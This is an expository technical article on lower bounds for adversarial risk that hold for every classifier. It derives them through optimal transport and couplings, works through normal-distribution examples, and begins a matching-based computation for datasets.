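# Lower bounds on adversarial error that hold for every classifier, and robustness measures for a given classifier

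## Adversarial risk and the three questions asked about it

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. Machine learning produces these rules by fitting them to labelled examples, and the usual measure of a rule's quality is the share of new, unaltered inputs it labels wrongly. From 2013 onwards, researchers showed that an alteration too slight for a person to notice can make a highly accurate image classifier choose the wrong label. The altered input is an adversarial example, and presenting one to a classifier already in use is an evasion attack.

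Defences followed, and stronger attacks broke most of them, as Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal recount in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019). This record does not show whether the remaining error is a fault of the classifiers or a property of the data. Suppose an adversary can alter pictures of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 5 so that both become the same image. Every classifier must give that image a single label, so it gets at least one of the two altered pictures wrong. Someone whose model errs on 40 per cent of attacked inputs needs to know how much of that error no classifier could avoid before deciding whether to train longer, change the architecture or accept the error rate.

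### The budget and the risk

X denotes a random input and Y its label, which is −1 or 1. The budget ε is the largest distance the adversary may move an input, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, such as one pixel value. Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, so an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can move it an ℓ2 distance of up to 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74.

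The adversarial risk of a classifier f is the probability that some permitted change to a random input makes f err:

R_ε(f) = P(some x′ with d(X, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ Y)

Here d is the distance defined by the norm. The adversary knows the input, its label and the classifier, and needs only one point in the ball of radius ε around the input that f labels differently from the input's true label. So f fails on an input if it mislabels the input itself or gives different labels to two points in the ball. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) calls these two sets of inputs the "error region" and the "margin area".

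At ε = 0 the adversary cannot change the input, so R_0(f) is the ordinary risk, the error rate on clean inputs. The Bayes risk, R*_0, is the lowest ordinary risk any classifier can reach. Let η(x) be the probability that input x has label 1. The Bayes classifier picks the more likely label at each x and errs there with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). Averaging this probability over all inputs gives the Bayes risk, which is zero only if the input determines the label.

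The optimal adversarial risk R*_ε is the greatest lower bound of R_ε(f) over all measurable classifiers f. Choosing the best label for each input separately no longer works, because the label f gives at x also affects whether an attack succeeds on each input within ε of x. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) therefore gives a formula for R*_ε that replaces the average over single inputs with a transport cost D_ε, which is the smallest probability, over all ways of pairing the two classes, that paired inputs lie more than 2ε apart.

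Terminology varies between papers. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls a classifier that attains R*_ε an "adversarial Bayes classifier" and gives an example of a distribution that has several, with materially different decision regions. Other papers use "robust Bayes classifier" and "optimal robust risk". Bhagoji and colleagues use β for the budget.

The correct label is always that of the original input, so if the adversary moves a picture of a 3 into the region occupied by 5s, the right answer is still 3. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, place this definition in the "corrupted-instance" family and distinguish it from "error-region" risk, which compares f(x′) with the correct label at x′. Suppose every input below 0 has the label −1, every input above 0 has the label 1, and f follows this rule. Its error-region risk is zero,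 but its corrupted-instance risk is the probability that X falls within ε of 0. Corrupted-instance risk can be zero only if the two classes occupy regions at least 2ε apart, and a positive lower bound on it implies nothing about error-region risk.

Pydi and Jog also found that the set of points within ε of a Borel set (a member of the standard family of sets to which probability theory assigns probabilities) need not itself be Borel, so the probability in the definition may not exist for some decision regions. In Euclidean space, they solve this problem by using the larger family of Lebesgue measurable sets. The problem has led to incorrect proofs in the theory, but it does not arise when assessing a neural network.

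### Three questions

People use the word "robustness" for answers to three different questions.

| Question | Quantity | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| How robust is this classifier? | R_ε(f) | The classifier, the data distribution, the budget |
| How robust can a member of this class be? | inf_F R_ε, the infimum of R_ε(f) over f in F | The class, the data distribution, the budget |
| How robust can any classifier be? | R*_ε | The data distribution, the budget |

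The hypothesis class F is the set of classifiers a learner may choose from, such as linear classifiers or networks of one architecture. For any f in F the three quantities have a fixed order:

R*_ε ≤ inf_F R_ε ≤ R_ε(f)

Taking an infimum over fewer classifiers cannot lower it. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) state the left-hand inequality for any number of classes and for losses other than the error rate. They recommend the left-hand side as a benchmark for training because it is easier to compute than the infimum over a family of networks.

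The order limits what we can conclude from each number. If R*_ε is 0.3, every classifier fails on at least 30 per cent of attacked inputs, whatever its architecture. If R*_ε is 0, there may still be no network of a given size that comes near 0, and training may not find one even if it exists. The adversarial risk of a single classifier is only an upper bound on R*_ε, so a classifier with a risk of 0.9 leaves R*_ε anywhere between 0 and 0.9. A long run of broken defences is therefore evidence about the classifiers people have tried, but it cannot by itself show that the task is impossible.

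The contrast between these kinds of result goes back to the December 2019 first version of Pydi and Jog (2019), *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. They asked how much an adversary increases the classification error even with the best possible algorithm, and answered with a classifier-agnostic lower bound computed from the data distribution and the budget alone. They contrasted this bound with two bodies of earlier work. One used adversarial Rademacher complexity and sample complexity to bound the risk within a fixed class of classifiers. The other produced metrics for one trained classifier, including the CLEVER score and certificates (proofs that no permitted change alters a decision). Pydi and Jog (2021) published the journal version under the same title.

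Bhagoji and colleagues had proved a similar agnostic bound earlier that year, as Pydi and Jog acknowledge. That bound is the exact optimum over all measurable classifiers, but only a lower bound for a smaller class. In the 2019 paper, R*_ε can stand for an answer to either the second or the third question in the table, because Pydi and Jog first define it as an infimum over a hypothesis class and only later, for two-class problems, let the decision region be any closed set.

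### Splitting one classifier's risk into four parts

Subtracting neighbouring quantities in the ordering, and starting from the Bayes risk, gives an identity:

R_ε(f) = R*_0 + (R*_ε − R*_0) + (inf_F R_ε − R*_ε) + (R_ε(f) − inf_F R_ε)

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the identity holds for every distribution, class and classifier. None of the four terms is negative if f belongs to F. The unavoidable increase R*_ε − R*_0 cannot be negative because the adversary can always leave the input unchanged.

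Each term has a different remedy. More informative inputs, such as images from a sharper camera, lower the Bayes risk. The second term, the unavoidable increase, falls only if the adversary's budget shrinks or the inputs separate the classes more widely, so enlarging a network does not reduce it. The third term is the shortfall of the hypothesis class, and a richer class reduces it. The last is the shortfall of f within that class, which more data or better optimisation can reduce.

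The closest published version of the four-part decomposition has two terms. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) write the excess of R_ε(f) over the Bayes risk R*_0 as (R_ε(f) − R*_ε) + (R*_ε − R*_0), and call the second term the "irreducible cost of adversarial perturbations". Splitting the first term at the best member of F gives the four-part version. Ordinary learning theory uses the same split. *Resilient Linear Classification* (2017) calls the two pieces approximation error, for the class, and estimation error, for the classifier chosen from it.

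Papers measure "adversarial excess risk" from different benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues measure it from the Bayes risk, so their figure includes the unavoidable increase and stays positive even for a learner who knows the distribution perfectly. Other papers they discuss measure it from R*_ε or from the best robust linear classifier. These excess risks differ by terms of the identity, so comparing them requires adding the missing terms back first.

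### The four parts for two normal classes

In the following example, the labels −1 and 1 are equally likely, and inputs with label y are real numbers that follow a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The budget is ε = 0.5. Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

The Bayes classifier predicts label 1 for inputs at or above the threshold 0. It misclassifies an input with label −1 with probability Q(1) and, by symmetry, an input with label 1 with the same probability, so the Bayes risk is Q(1) = 0.159.

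An adversary can add 0.5 to every input with label −1 and subtract 0.5 from every input with label 1 without exceeding the budget. The classifier must then separate normal distributions with means −0.5 and 0.5, whose Bayes risk is Q(0.5) = 0.309, so R*_ε is at least 0.309. The threshold at 0 reaches that value, because the adversary can cause an error on an input with label −1 exactly when the input lies at or above −0.5, which has probability Q(0.5). Hence R*_ε = 0.309. Pydi and Jog prove the result for any two normal distributions on the line with equal variance, and Bhagoji and colleagues prove it in any number of dimensions with a shared covariance, where a linear classifier is again optimal.

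Now let f have its threshold at 0.3. An input with label −1 fails if it lies at or above −0.2, with probability Q(0.8) = 0.212. An input with label 1 fails if it lies below 0.8, with probability Q(0.2) = 0.421. The average is 0.316. If F is the set of all thresholds, F contains the optimal classifier and the class has no shortfall, so the four parts are

0.316 = 0.159 + 0.150 + 0 + 0.008

where the last digits differ by rounding. About 97.5 per cent of this classifier's adversarial error is beyond the reach of any redesign. Its excess risk is 0.158 measured from the Bayes risk and 0.008 measured from R*_ε.

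The split between the last two parts depends on F. If F contained only thresholds at 0.3 or above, f would be its best member, and the 0.008 would count toward the class's part instead of the classifier's.

It is tempting to skip the identity and look at how far a classifier's error rises under attack. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that splits R_ε(f) in this way, into the ordinary risk and a boundary term for inputs that f labels correctly until the adversary moves them. The split is exact and useful, but the boundary term does not rank classifiers:

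| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.5 | Boundary term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.150 |
| Threshold at 0.3 | 0.169 | 0.316 | 0.147 |
| Always answers 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The best classifier of the three loses the most under attack. The one that ignores its input loses nothing.

The optimal classifier also changes as the budget grows. R*_ε rises from 0.159 at ε = 0 to 0.401 at ε = 0.75, and reaches 0.5 at ε = 1, half the distance between the means. From ε = 1 on, a constant answer is optimal. Above ε = 1, the threshold at 0 does worse than a constant answer, with an adversarial risk of 0.691 at ε = 1.5.

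### Classifiers fixed in advance and classifiers chosen from data

These calculations assume a known distribution. In practice an analyst has n labelled examples and estimates a classifier's risk by its empirical risk, the share of those examples it gets wrong. Suppose first that f was fixed before the examples were collected. Each example is then an independent trial that fails with probability R_0(f). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the estimate differs from the true risk by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). With 1,000 examples, the estimate is within 0.043 of the true risk with probability at least 95 per cent, however complicated f is. The same holds for R_ε(f), provided the analyst can determine for every example whether a successful perturbation exists. An attack that misses some of these perturbations makes the estimate too low.

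The guarantee fails for a classifier that the learner picked because it did well on those same examples. For example, if 1,000 classifiers answer at random on ten examples whose labels are coin tosses, each classifier has a true risk of 0.5, but the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62 per cent. A learner who picks the best performer will then report an error of zero. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each classifier separately, but picking the best performer favours classifiers whose error was underestimated by chance.

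Uniform convergence means that the largest gap between empirical and true risk over all of F shrinks to zero as n grows, so the guarantee covers whichever classifier the learner picks. For a finite class, this widens the margin only slightly. Adding up the failure probabilities of 1,000 classifiers gives the bound 2,000exp(−2nt²), and with 1,000 examples the margin at 95 per cent confidence widens from 0.043 for one classifier to 0.073 for all 1,000.

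Addition does not work for an infinite class, such as all thresholds on a line. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead measures how many labellings the classifiers can produce. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. A rule that outputs 1 at or above its threshold and −1 below it can give a single point either label. Given two points, no such rule can label the left one 1 and the right one −1, so the VC dimension is 1. On ten distinct points, these rules produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings. A finite VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence for every distribution, and the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the dimension.

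Rademacher complexity measures the same richness on the sample at hand. Attach to each example x_i a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, find the member of the class that agrees best with the signs, and average over the signs:

Rad(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i) ]

For thresholds and two distinct points, three of the four sign patterns allow perfect agreement, which scores 1, and the best score for the fourth is 0, so the complexity is 3/4. A single classifier fixed in advance has complexity 0, since random signs agree with it half the time on average. If the complexity is computed from the classifiers' losses instead of their labels and averaged over samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier in the class has a true risk that exceeds its empirical risk by more than twice the complexity plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Adversarial Rademacher complexity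 uses each classifier's worst-case loss within the budget in place of its ordinary loss.

In the normal example, these tools apply to the last term of the identity. If a learner puts the threshold midway between the two sample means, with six examples from each class, the threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.29 around 0, so a value near 0.3 is typical. The tools don't help bound R*_ε. The set of all measurable classifiers can label any finite set of distinct points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite and its Rademacher complexity stays at 1 for any number of distinct examples. A lower bound that holds for every classifier has to be derived from the two class distributions.

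## Finding the lowest possible adversarial error for a known distribution

If an adversary can make two inputs of different classes identical, as with the handwritten 3 and 5, every classifier fails on at least one of them. One such pair hardly affects the error rate, but if an analyst can sort inputs with 60 per cent of the probability into such pairs, every classifier fails on at least 30 per cent of attacked inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues derive their lower bound from families of these pairs. Over all measurable classifiers, the best family gives the optimal adversarial risk exactly, so an analyst can look for the best pairing instead of the best classifier.

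### From pairs of inputs to a lower bound

Let p₊ be the distribution of inputs with label 1 and p₋ the distribution of inputs with label −1, and suppose the two labels are equally likely. A coupling is a joint distribution of a pair (X₊, X₋) in which X₊ follows p₊ and X₋ follows p₋. It describes one way to match all of one class with all of the other, and there are usually infinitely many ways to do this.

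Take any classifier f and any coupling. Call f safe on an input if it gives the correct label everywhere in the ball of radius ε around that input. Two points of ordinary space that lie at most 2ε apart have a midpoint within ε of both. Since f gives the midpoint one label, it is safe on at most one of the two. If the points lie further apart, f may be safe on both. So every pair satisfies

1[f safe on X₊] + 1[f safe on X₋] ≤ 1 + 1[d(X₊, X₋) > 2ε]

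where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the coupling, the left side becomes 2(1 − R_ε(f)), and rearranging gives

R_ε(f) ≥ ½(1 − P(d(X₊, X₋) > 2ε)).

The right side does not involve f, so any coupling at all yields a bound on every classifier. A poor coupling yields a low bound, never a false one. The best coupling makes distant pairs as rare as possible, and this smallest probability is the transport cost:

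D_ε(p₊, p₋) = inf over couplings of P(d(X₊, X₋) > 2ε)

The name comes from optimal transport, the study of how to reshape one pile of mass into another at the lowest total cost. For D_ε, moving a unit of mass costs 0 if the distance is at most 2ε and 1 if it is longer. At ε = 0, every move costs 1 per unit of mass, and D_0 is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Pydi and Jog show that the cost is not a distance for positive ε, using three classes concentrated at the points 0, 2ε and 4ε. The cost is 0 between neighbouring classes but 1 between the outer two.

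### The transport theorem

The bound from the best coupling is exact:

R*_ε = ½(1 − D_ε(p₊, p₋))

At ε = 0 this is the classical formula for the Bayes risk. Bhagoji and colleagues proved the equality first, and Pydi and Jog found a shorter proof.

For example, suppose the two labels are equally likely, inputs with label 1 are uniform on [0, 1], and every input with label −1 equals 0. The only coupling pairs every input with label 1 with 0, and a pair is more than 2ε apart with probability 1 − 2ε. The theorem therefore gives R*_ε = ε for budgets up to ½. The classifier that predicts −1 for inputs up to ε and 1 for larger inputs attains this value. The adversary cannot move 0 past ε, so it causes no errors on label −1. It can move an input with label 1 down to ε only if the input is at most 2ε, which has probability 2ε within that class, so the total error is ½ · 2ε = ε.

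For the general proof, let A be the region where a classifier answers 1. Write A ⊕ ε for the set of all points within ε of A, and A ⊖ ε for the points whose whole ε-ball lies inside A. An input with label −1 fails if it lies in A ⊕ ε, because the adversary can then move it into A. An input with label 1 is safe if it lies in A ⊖ ε. The risk is therefore

R_ε = ½[1 − (p₊(A ⊖ ε) − p₋(A ⊕ ε))]

and the best classifier maximises the difference in the inner brackets.

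The transport cost has a description in terms of sets as well. Take any set B. Free moves carry the class 1 mass in B only to places in B ⊕ 2ε, and the other class has room there for a mass of p₋(B ⊕ 2ε). If p₊(B) is larger, the excess must travel further and pay. Every B thus gives a lower bound on D_ε, and by Strassen's theorem the largest of these bounds is D_ε itself:

D_ε = sup over closed B of p₊(B) − p₋(B ⊕ 2ε)

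We now show that the two maximisations have the same value. Given a classifier region A, let B = A ⊖ ε. Then B ⊕ ε lies inside A, so B ⊕ 2ε lies inside A ⊕ ε. B therefore gives at least as large a value in Strassen's maximisation as A gives in the one for the risk. Conversely, given any B, let the classifier answer 1 on A = B ⊕ ε. Then B lies inside A ⊖ ε, and A ⊕ ε equals B ⊕ 2ε, so A gives at least as large a value as B.

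The factor of two arises because the adversary attacks both classes. To be safe, inputs with label 1 need a margin of ε inside the region, and inputs with label −1 need a margin of ε outside it. In the running example, with two normal classes centred at −1 and 1 and ε = 0.5, the best region is A = [0, ∞) and B is [0.5, ∞). Strassen's difference is 0.691 − 0.309 = 0.383, up to rounding, which gives the risk of 0.309 found earlier.

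### Conditions for the equality

The argument used midpoints to show that f cannot be safe on both members of a close pair, and again to equate two growths by ε with one growth by 2ε. Euclidean space has midpoints under any norm, but a restricted set of inputs may not. Suppose an image has four pixels, the adversary may only produce whole grey levels, and the budget is an ℓ2 distance of 1. The images (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) are exactly 2 apart, so D_ε counts them as a pair that the adversary can merge. But the adversary can change only one pixel by one level, so it cannot make the two images identical. If each image made up one class, the formula would give ½, although the lowest possible error is 0. Without midpoints, the formula can therefore overstate the unavoidable error, so it may not be a valid lower bound.

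The general theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues avoids the problem by replacing the distance test. It assigns a pair the value 1 if the sets of inputs that the adversary can reach from each member don't intersect, and 0 if they do. Because this version needs no distance, it covers adversaries that erase pixels, even though no distance on the input space describes which images they can produce. This example comes from Dohmatob (2020), *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption*. The theorem requires the reachable sets to be closed and non-empty and not to expand suddenly as the input moves.

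Bhagoji and colleagues allow every measurable decision region and Pydi and Jog only closed ones, yet both obtain the same minimum error, so irregular regions do not help a classifier. The set A ⊕ ε can also be defined in different ways, either as the union of all closed ε-balls around points of A or as the set of points whose distance from A is at most ε. For A = (0, 1], the first definition gives (−ε, 1 + ε], while the second also includes −ε, which the adversary can move arbitrarily close to A but not into it. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog prove that in Euclidean space the two versions differ only by a set of zero volume, so they give every classifier the same risk if both classes have densities. If the classes consist of finitely many points, as in a dataset, an input can lie at a point that only one version includes, and the computed risk of a given classifier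 then depends on the definition used.

Bhagoji and colleagues also prove that some measurable classifier attains R*_ε, so the infimum is a minimum. They build the classifier from an optimal coupling, starting with the inputs of class 1 whose partners are out of reach. They make the classifier safe on these inputs, so it must fail on every input of class −1 that the adversary can merge with one of them. The coupling pairs each of these failures with a nearby input of class 1, on which the classifier can now be safe. Making it safe there causes further failures in class −1, and the construction continues. It never reaches an input of class −1 whose own partner is out of reach, because re-pairing the inputs along the chain would then leave fewer pairs out of reach, which is impossible if the coupling is optimal. García Trillos and García Trillos cite an existence proof for problems with more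 than two classes.

For classes with unequal probabilities, Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper extends Strassen's theorem to distributions with different total mass. The optimal risk is then the largest amount of probability that a partial matching can pair within a distance of 2ε, counting each pair once. With equal classes this amount is ½(1 − D_ε). If one class has a probability of 0.1, no matching can pair more than 0.1, and a classifier that always gives the common label has a risk of 0.1 against any adversary. A lower bound of 0.08 is therefore close to the maximum possible optimal risk in this case, but far below the maximum of 0.5 for equal classes.

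### Matching a coupling with a classifier

The theorem suggests a way to find exact answers by hand, which Pydi and Jog use throughout their 2019 paper. An analyst proposes a coupling and computes how often its pairs lie more than 2ε apart, which gives a lower bound on R*_ε. The analyst then proposes a classifier and computes its adversarial risk, which gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, the coupling and the classifier are both optimal. Otherwise, R*_ε lies between the bounds.

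For two normal classes on the line with equal variance, the natural classifier puts its threshold halfway between the means. To construct the coupling, we shift the density curve of one class towards the other by 2ε and find the area where the two curves overlap. The mass in the overlap moves by exactly 2ε, at zero transport cost, and the rest can go anywhere. In the running example at ε = 0.5, the overlap is 0.617, so the lower bound is half of that, 0.309, which equals the adversarial risk of the threshold at 0.

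An obvious coupling can give a useless lower bound. Pydi and Jog consider normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, and a budget of 0.1. The order-preserving coupling matches the smallest inputs of one class with the smallest of the other, and so on upwards, which moves every input by exactly 1. Every pair is then more than 0.2 apart, so the lower bound is 0. The overlap coupling shows that R*_ε is Q(0.4) = 0.345. It moves some mass a long way so that the rest moves at most 0.2.

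In one dimension, the order-preserving coupling determines whether any classifier can beat a constant answer. Pydi and Jog prove that D_ε is 0, and hence R*_ε is ½, exactly when the matching quantiles of the two classes never differ by more than 2ε. In any number of dimensions, the condition is W_∞ ≤ 2ε, where W_∞ is the largest distance between paired inputs, minimized over all couplings. In the running example, the matching quantiles all differ by 2, so no classifier beats a constant answer once ε reaches 1.

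### Normal classes with a shared covariance

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem for normally distributed classes in any number of dimensions. Inputs with label y have mean yμ, where μ is a vector, and both classes have the covariance matrix Σ. The adversary can add any vector z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε to an input, where ‖·‖ is the norm used to measure the size of the change.

Suppose it subtracts the same z from every input with label 1 and adds it to every input with label −1. The two classes remain normal with covariance Σ, but their means are now μ − z and −(μ − z). The best classifier for the shifted classes errs with probability Q(α), where α is the distance of each mean from the midpoint in units of standard deviation. The strongest attack of this kind solves

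α* = min √((μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)) subject to ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

This is a convex program, so any local minimum is global and standard software finds it quickly. Shifting both classes and then matching the parts that overlap defines a coupling, so R*_ε is at least Q(α*).

For the upper bound, consider a linear classifier that answers with the sign of wᵀx. The adversary can change wᵀx by at most ε‖w‖_*, where ‖w‖_* is the largest value of wᵀz over vectors z of norm 1. The classifier's adversarial risk is therefore

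Q((wᵀμ − ε‖w‖_*) / √(wᵀΣw)).

By convex duality, there is a w for which the fraction equals α*. The bounds are then equal, so R*_ε = Q(α*) and a linear classifier is optimal among all measurable classifiers.

How the optimal w depends on the budget is a matter of geometry. If the adversary's norm has the same shape as the noise, as with an ℓ2 budget and Σ equal to the identity, the best shift points straight along μ and one classifier is optimal at every budget up to the point where the classes merge. The solution changes with the budget for an ℓ∞ adversary. With Σ equal to the identity, the program splits into separate coordinates. The adversary shifts each coordinate towards zero by ε, or by the whole of |μ_i| if that is smaller, which leaves

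α* = √(Σ_i max(|μ_i| − ε, 0)²).

A feature whose mean is no larger than the budget disappears from the formula, and the optimal classifier gives it a weight of zero. Take one strong feature with mean 1 and 100 weak ones with mean 0.2, all independent with variance 1:

| ℓ∞ budget | R*_ε | Ordinary risk of the optimal robust classifier | Adversarial risk of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
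| 0 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.016 | 0.097 |
| 0.2 | 0.212 | 0.159 | 0.360 |
| 0.25 | 0.227 | 0.159 | 0.545 |

The weak features together carry most of the information, so any sensible classifier would use them if there were no adversary. At a budget of 0.2, the adversary removes the information in all of them, so the optimal classifier uses only the strong feature and its ordinary risk is twelve times the Bayes risk. At a budget of 0.25, the Bayes classifier does worse under attack than a classifier that always gives the same answer. In this model, ordinary accuracy and robustness conflict because the adversary's norm doesn't match the shape of the noise. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute "non-robust features", which help on clean inputs but not on attacked ones, to the same mismatch.

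### Two normal classes that differ only in spread

For two one-dimensional normal distributions with the same variance, the optimal threshold does not change as the allowed perturbation grows, until giving every input the same label becomes optimal. This no longer holds when the variances differ, even if the means are equal. Suppose both classes are normal with mean 0, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation 0.5. A sensible classifier assigns inputs between −m and m to the narrow class and inputs outside that range to the wide class, for some threshold m.

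Without an adversary, m is the point where the two density curves cross. Under attack, Pydi and Jog show that the optimal m satisfies f(m + ε) = g(m − ε), where f is the wide density and g the narrow one. The reason is that inputs of the wide class are safe only beyond m + ε, while inputs of the narrow class fail from m − ε outwards. At the optimum, a small shift of the boundary gains as much on one class as it loses on the other. For these two standard deviations the condition is a quadratic equation with the solution

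m = [5ε + √(16ε² + 6 ln 2)] / 3.

At ε = 0 the boundary is at 0.680, and at ε = 0.3 it is at 1.289. The optimal risk is

R*_ε = ½ − Q(m + ε) + Q((m − ε)/0.5),

which rises from 0.339 to 0.468. Keeping the old boundary at ε = 0.3 would give an adversarial risk of 0.560, worse than a constant answer. Moving the boundary has a price on clean inputs, where the error grows from 0.339 to 0.406. It also divides the failures very unevenly: at ε = 0.3 the optimal classifier fails on 89 per cent of attacked inputs from the wide class and on 5 per cent from the narrow one. The average of 0.468 hides this imbalance, so an application in which one kind of error matters more needs a different loss or different class weights.

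Pydi and Jog prove optimality with a coupling in five pieces. The central piece stays in place, because the narrow density is higher there and covers all of the wide one. The two outer tails of the narrow class move outwards by 2ε and fit under the tails of the wide class. Between the centre and the tails, an order-preserving map moves mass by at most 2ε. The remaining mass, a surplus of 0.064 in the wide tails, is D_ε. The same construction works for two normals that differ in both mean and variance, and Pydi and Jog find similar couplings for uniform and triangular distributions.

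The surplus never vanishes completely, because the distance between matching quantiles of these two classes grows without bound in the tails. W_∞ is therefore infinite, and R*_ε stays below ½ at every budget. At ε = 1 the optimal risk is about 0.49999, so the difference from ½ has no practical importance.

### What the Wasserstein distance gives away

Finding the best coupling for D_ε is hard for most distributions, so a more familiar distance is a tempting substitute. The p-Wasserstein distance W_p is the smallest value, over all couplings, of the p-th root of the average of d(X₊, X₋)^p. Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large value by the average, turns the theorem into

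R*_ε ≥ ½[1 − (W_p / 2ε)^p].

Pydi and Jog proved this bound, and Dohmatob independently obtained a weaker version with ε in place of 2ε. In the running example, W_p equals 2 for every p, because shifting one class onto the other moves each input by 2 and no coupling has a smaller average distance.

| ε | R*_ε | Bound, p = 1 | Bound, p = 2 | Bound, p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.309 | negative | negative | negative |
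| 0.75 | 0.401 | negative | negative | negative |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.491 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.4995 |

For budgets below 1, the only ones at which a classifier can beat a constant answer, no choice of p helps. The Wasserstein distance weights every move by a power of its length, so minimizing it favours many moderate moves, each too long for the adversary, over the mixture of very long moves and moves within the adversary's reach that is optimal for D_ε. A larger p improves the bound above ε = 1, but this is peculiar to classes that are shifted copies of each other. For the two centred normals at ε = 0.3, p = 1 gives a bound of 0.168 and p = 2 gives 0.153, while the true value is 0.468. A low or negative Wasserstein bound is therefore no evidence that the task permits robust classification.

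Distributionally robust learning uses a Wasserstein distance as the adversary's budget. The adversary may replace each class distribution with any other within a W_p distance of ε, which for p = 1 limits the average move but not any single move. Pydi and Jog prove that this adversary is at least as strong as one that moves every input by at most ε, and that the two are equally strong when p is infinite. For the uniform class on [0, 1] and the class concentrated at 0, with ε = ¼, the optimal risk is ¼ if every single move must stay within the budget. If only the average move must, the adversary can spread both classes evenly over [0, ½] and force a risk of ½. Pydi and Jog illustrate the difference with the same two classes at ε = ¾, but their own theorem gives ½ for both adversaries at that budget. A lower bound on the risk against the average-budget adversary may not be a lower bound on R*_ε,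 but any classifier's risk against that adversary is a valid upper bound on R*_ε.

### Bounds from tails, moments and noise

Dohmatob asks what one can prove knowing only coarse properties of the classes, such as how quickly their tails fall off. His transport cost is zero for a pair of inputs if the adversary can turn one directly into the other, so for a budget ε the threshold is ε rather than 2ε. The resulting bound is valid but equals the optimal risk at half the budget. In the running example at ε = 0.5, the bound is Q(0.75) = 0.227, while the optimal risk is 0.309. His remark that the bound is exact in spaces with midpoints holds only with the threshold 2ε.

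His bound for light tails needs a centre for each class and a function a(t) that limits the probability of an input lying further than t from its centre. Let Δ be the distance between the centres. If both members of a pair lie within ε − Δ/2 of their own centres, the triangle inequality puts them at most 2ε apart. With the 2ε threshold, the bound becomes

R*_ε ≥ ½ − a(ε − Δ/2), for ε > Δ/2.

Dohmatob's version has a((ε − Δ)/2) instead. For the running example, the stronger form gives 0.18 at ε = 2 and 0.45 at ε = 3, while Dohmatob's gives no useful bound at ε = 3. The stronger form is still loose compared with the exact value, which reaches ½ at ε = 1, but it holds for every pair of distributions with the same centres and tails.

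Another of his theorems uses only a bound on the mean squared distance of inputs from some fixed point. If this quantity, averaged over the two classes, is at most v, then R*_ε ≥ ½(1 − v/ε²). Similar bounds hold for other increasing convex functions of the distance. In the running example v is 2, so the bound is 0.25 at ε = 2. The same bound holds for any two equally likely classes with that mean squared distance, however they are arranged. These bounds become useful only once the budget is comparable with the spread of the data.

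Dohmatob also replaces the adversary with random noise that doesn't depend on the label or the classifier. The optimal risk is then the ordinary Bayes risk of the two blurred classes. For normal noise with standard deviation s, his method gives a lower bound of Q(W_1/(2s)), which, unlike the Wasserstein bound above, is always positive. In the running example, noise with standard deviation 0.5 raises the optimal risk from 0.159 to 0.186, whereas an adversary with a budget of 0.5 raises it to 0.309. Noise of any finite strength leaves the risk below ½, which the adversary reaches at a budget of 1. Testing with random noise therefore can't replace calculating R*_ε.

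Dohmatob uses his formulas to recommend ordinary training on data that an adversary has already altered. Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper gives this some support by showing that, in Euclidean space, R*_ε equals the Bayes risk of some pair of distributions that the adversary can produce. The adversary therefore loses nothing by fixing its attack before it sees the classifier. The optimal robust classifier is then a best response to the fixed attack, but other classifiers may be equally good responses and much less robust. In the running example at ε = 1.5, an optimal attack moves both classes onto the same normal distribution centred at 0. Every classifier has a risk of ½ on that data, so training on it does not favour a constant answer over a threshold at 0. Against an adversary that reacts to the classifier, the constant answer still has a risk of ½, but the threshold has a risk of 0.691.

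## Computing the lower bound for a dataset

The exact answers so far depend on class distributions with known formulas, which nobody has for photographs. But the transport theorem also covers the distribution that gives each of the N labelled points in a dataset a probability of 1/N. For two finite classes, finding the best coupling becomes finding the best matching between points, which a computer can do quickly. The result is the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach on those N points, which may differ from R*_ε for the population they came from.

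### Two classes

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the norm and the budget ε.
2. Compute the distance from every point of one class to every point of the other. Distances within a class play no role.
3. Join two points with an edge if they lie at most 2ε apart. The points and edges form the conflict graph.
4. Find a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of edges with no point in common.
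5. Divide the number of edges in the matching by N.

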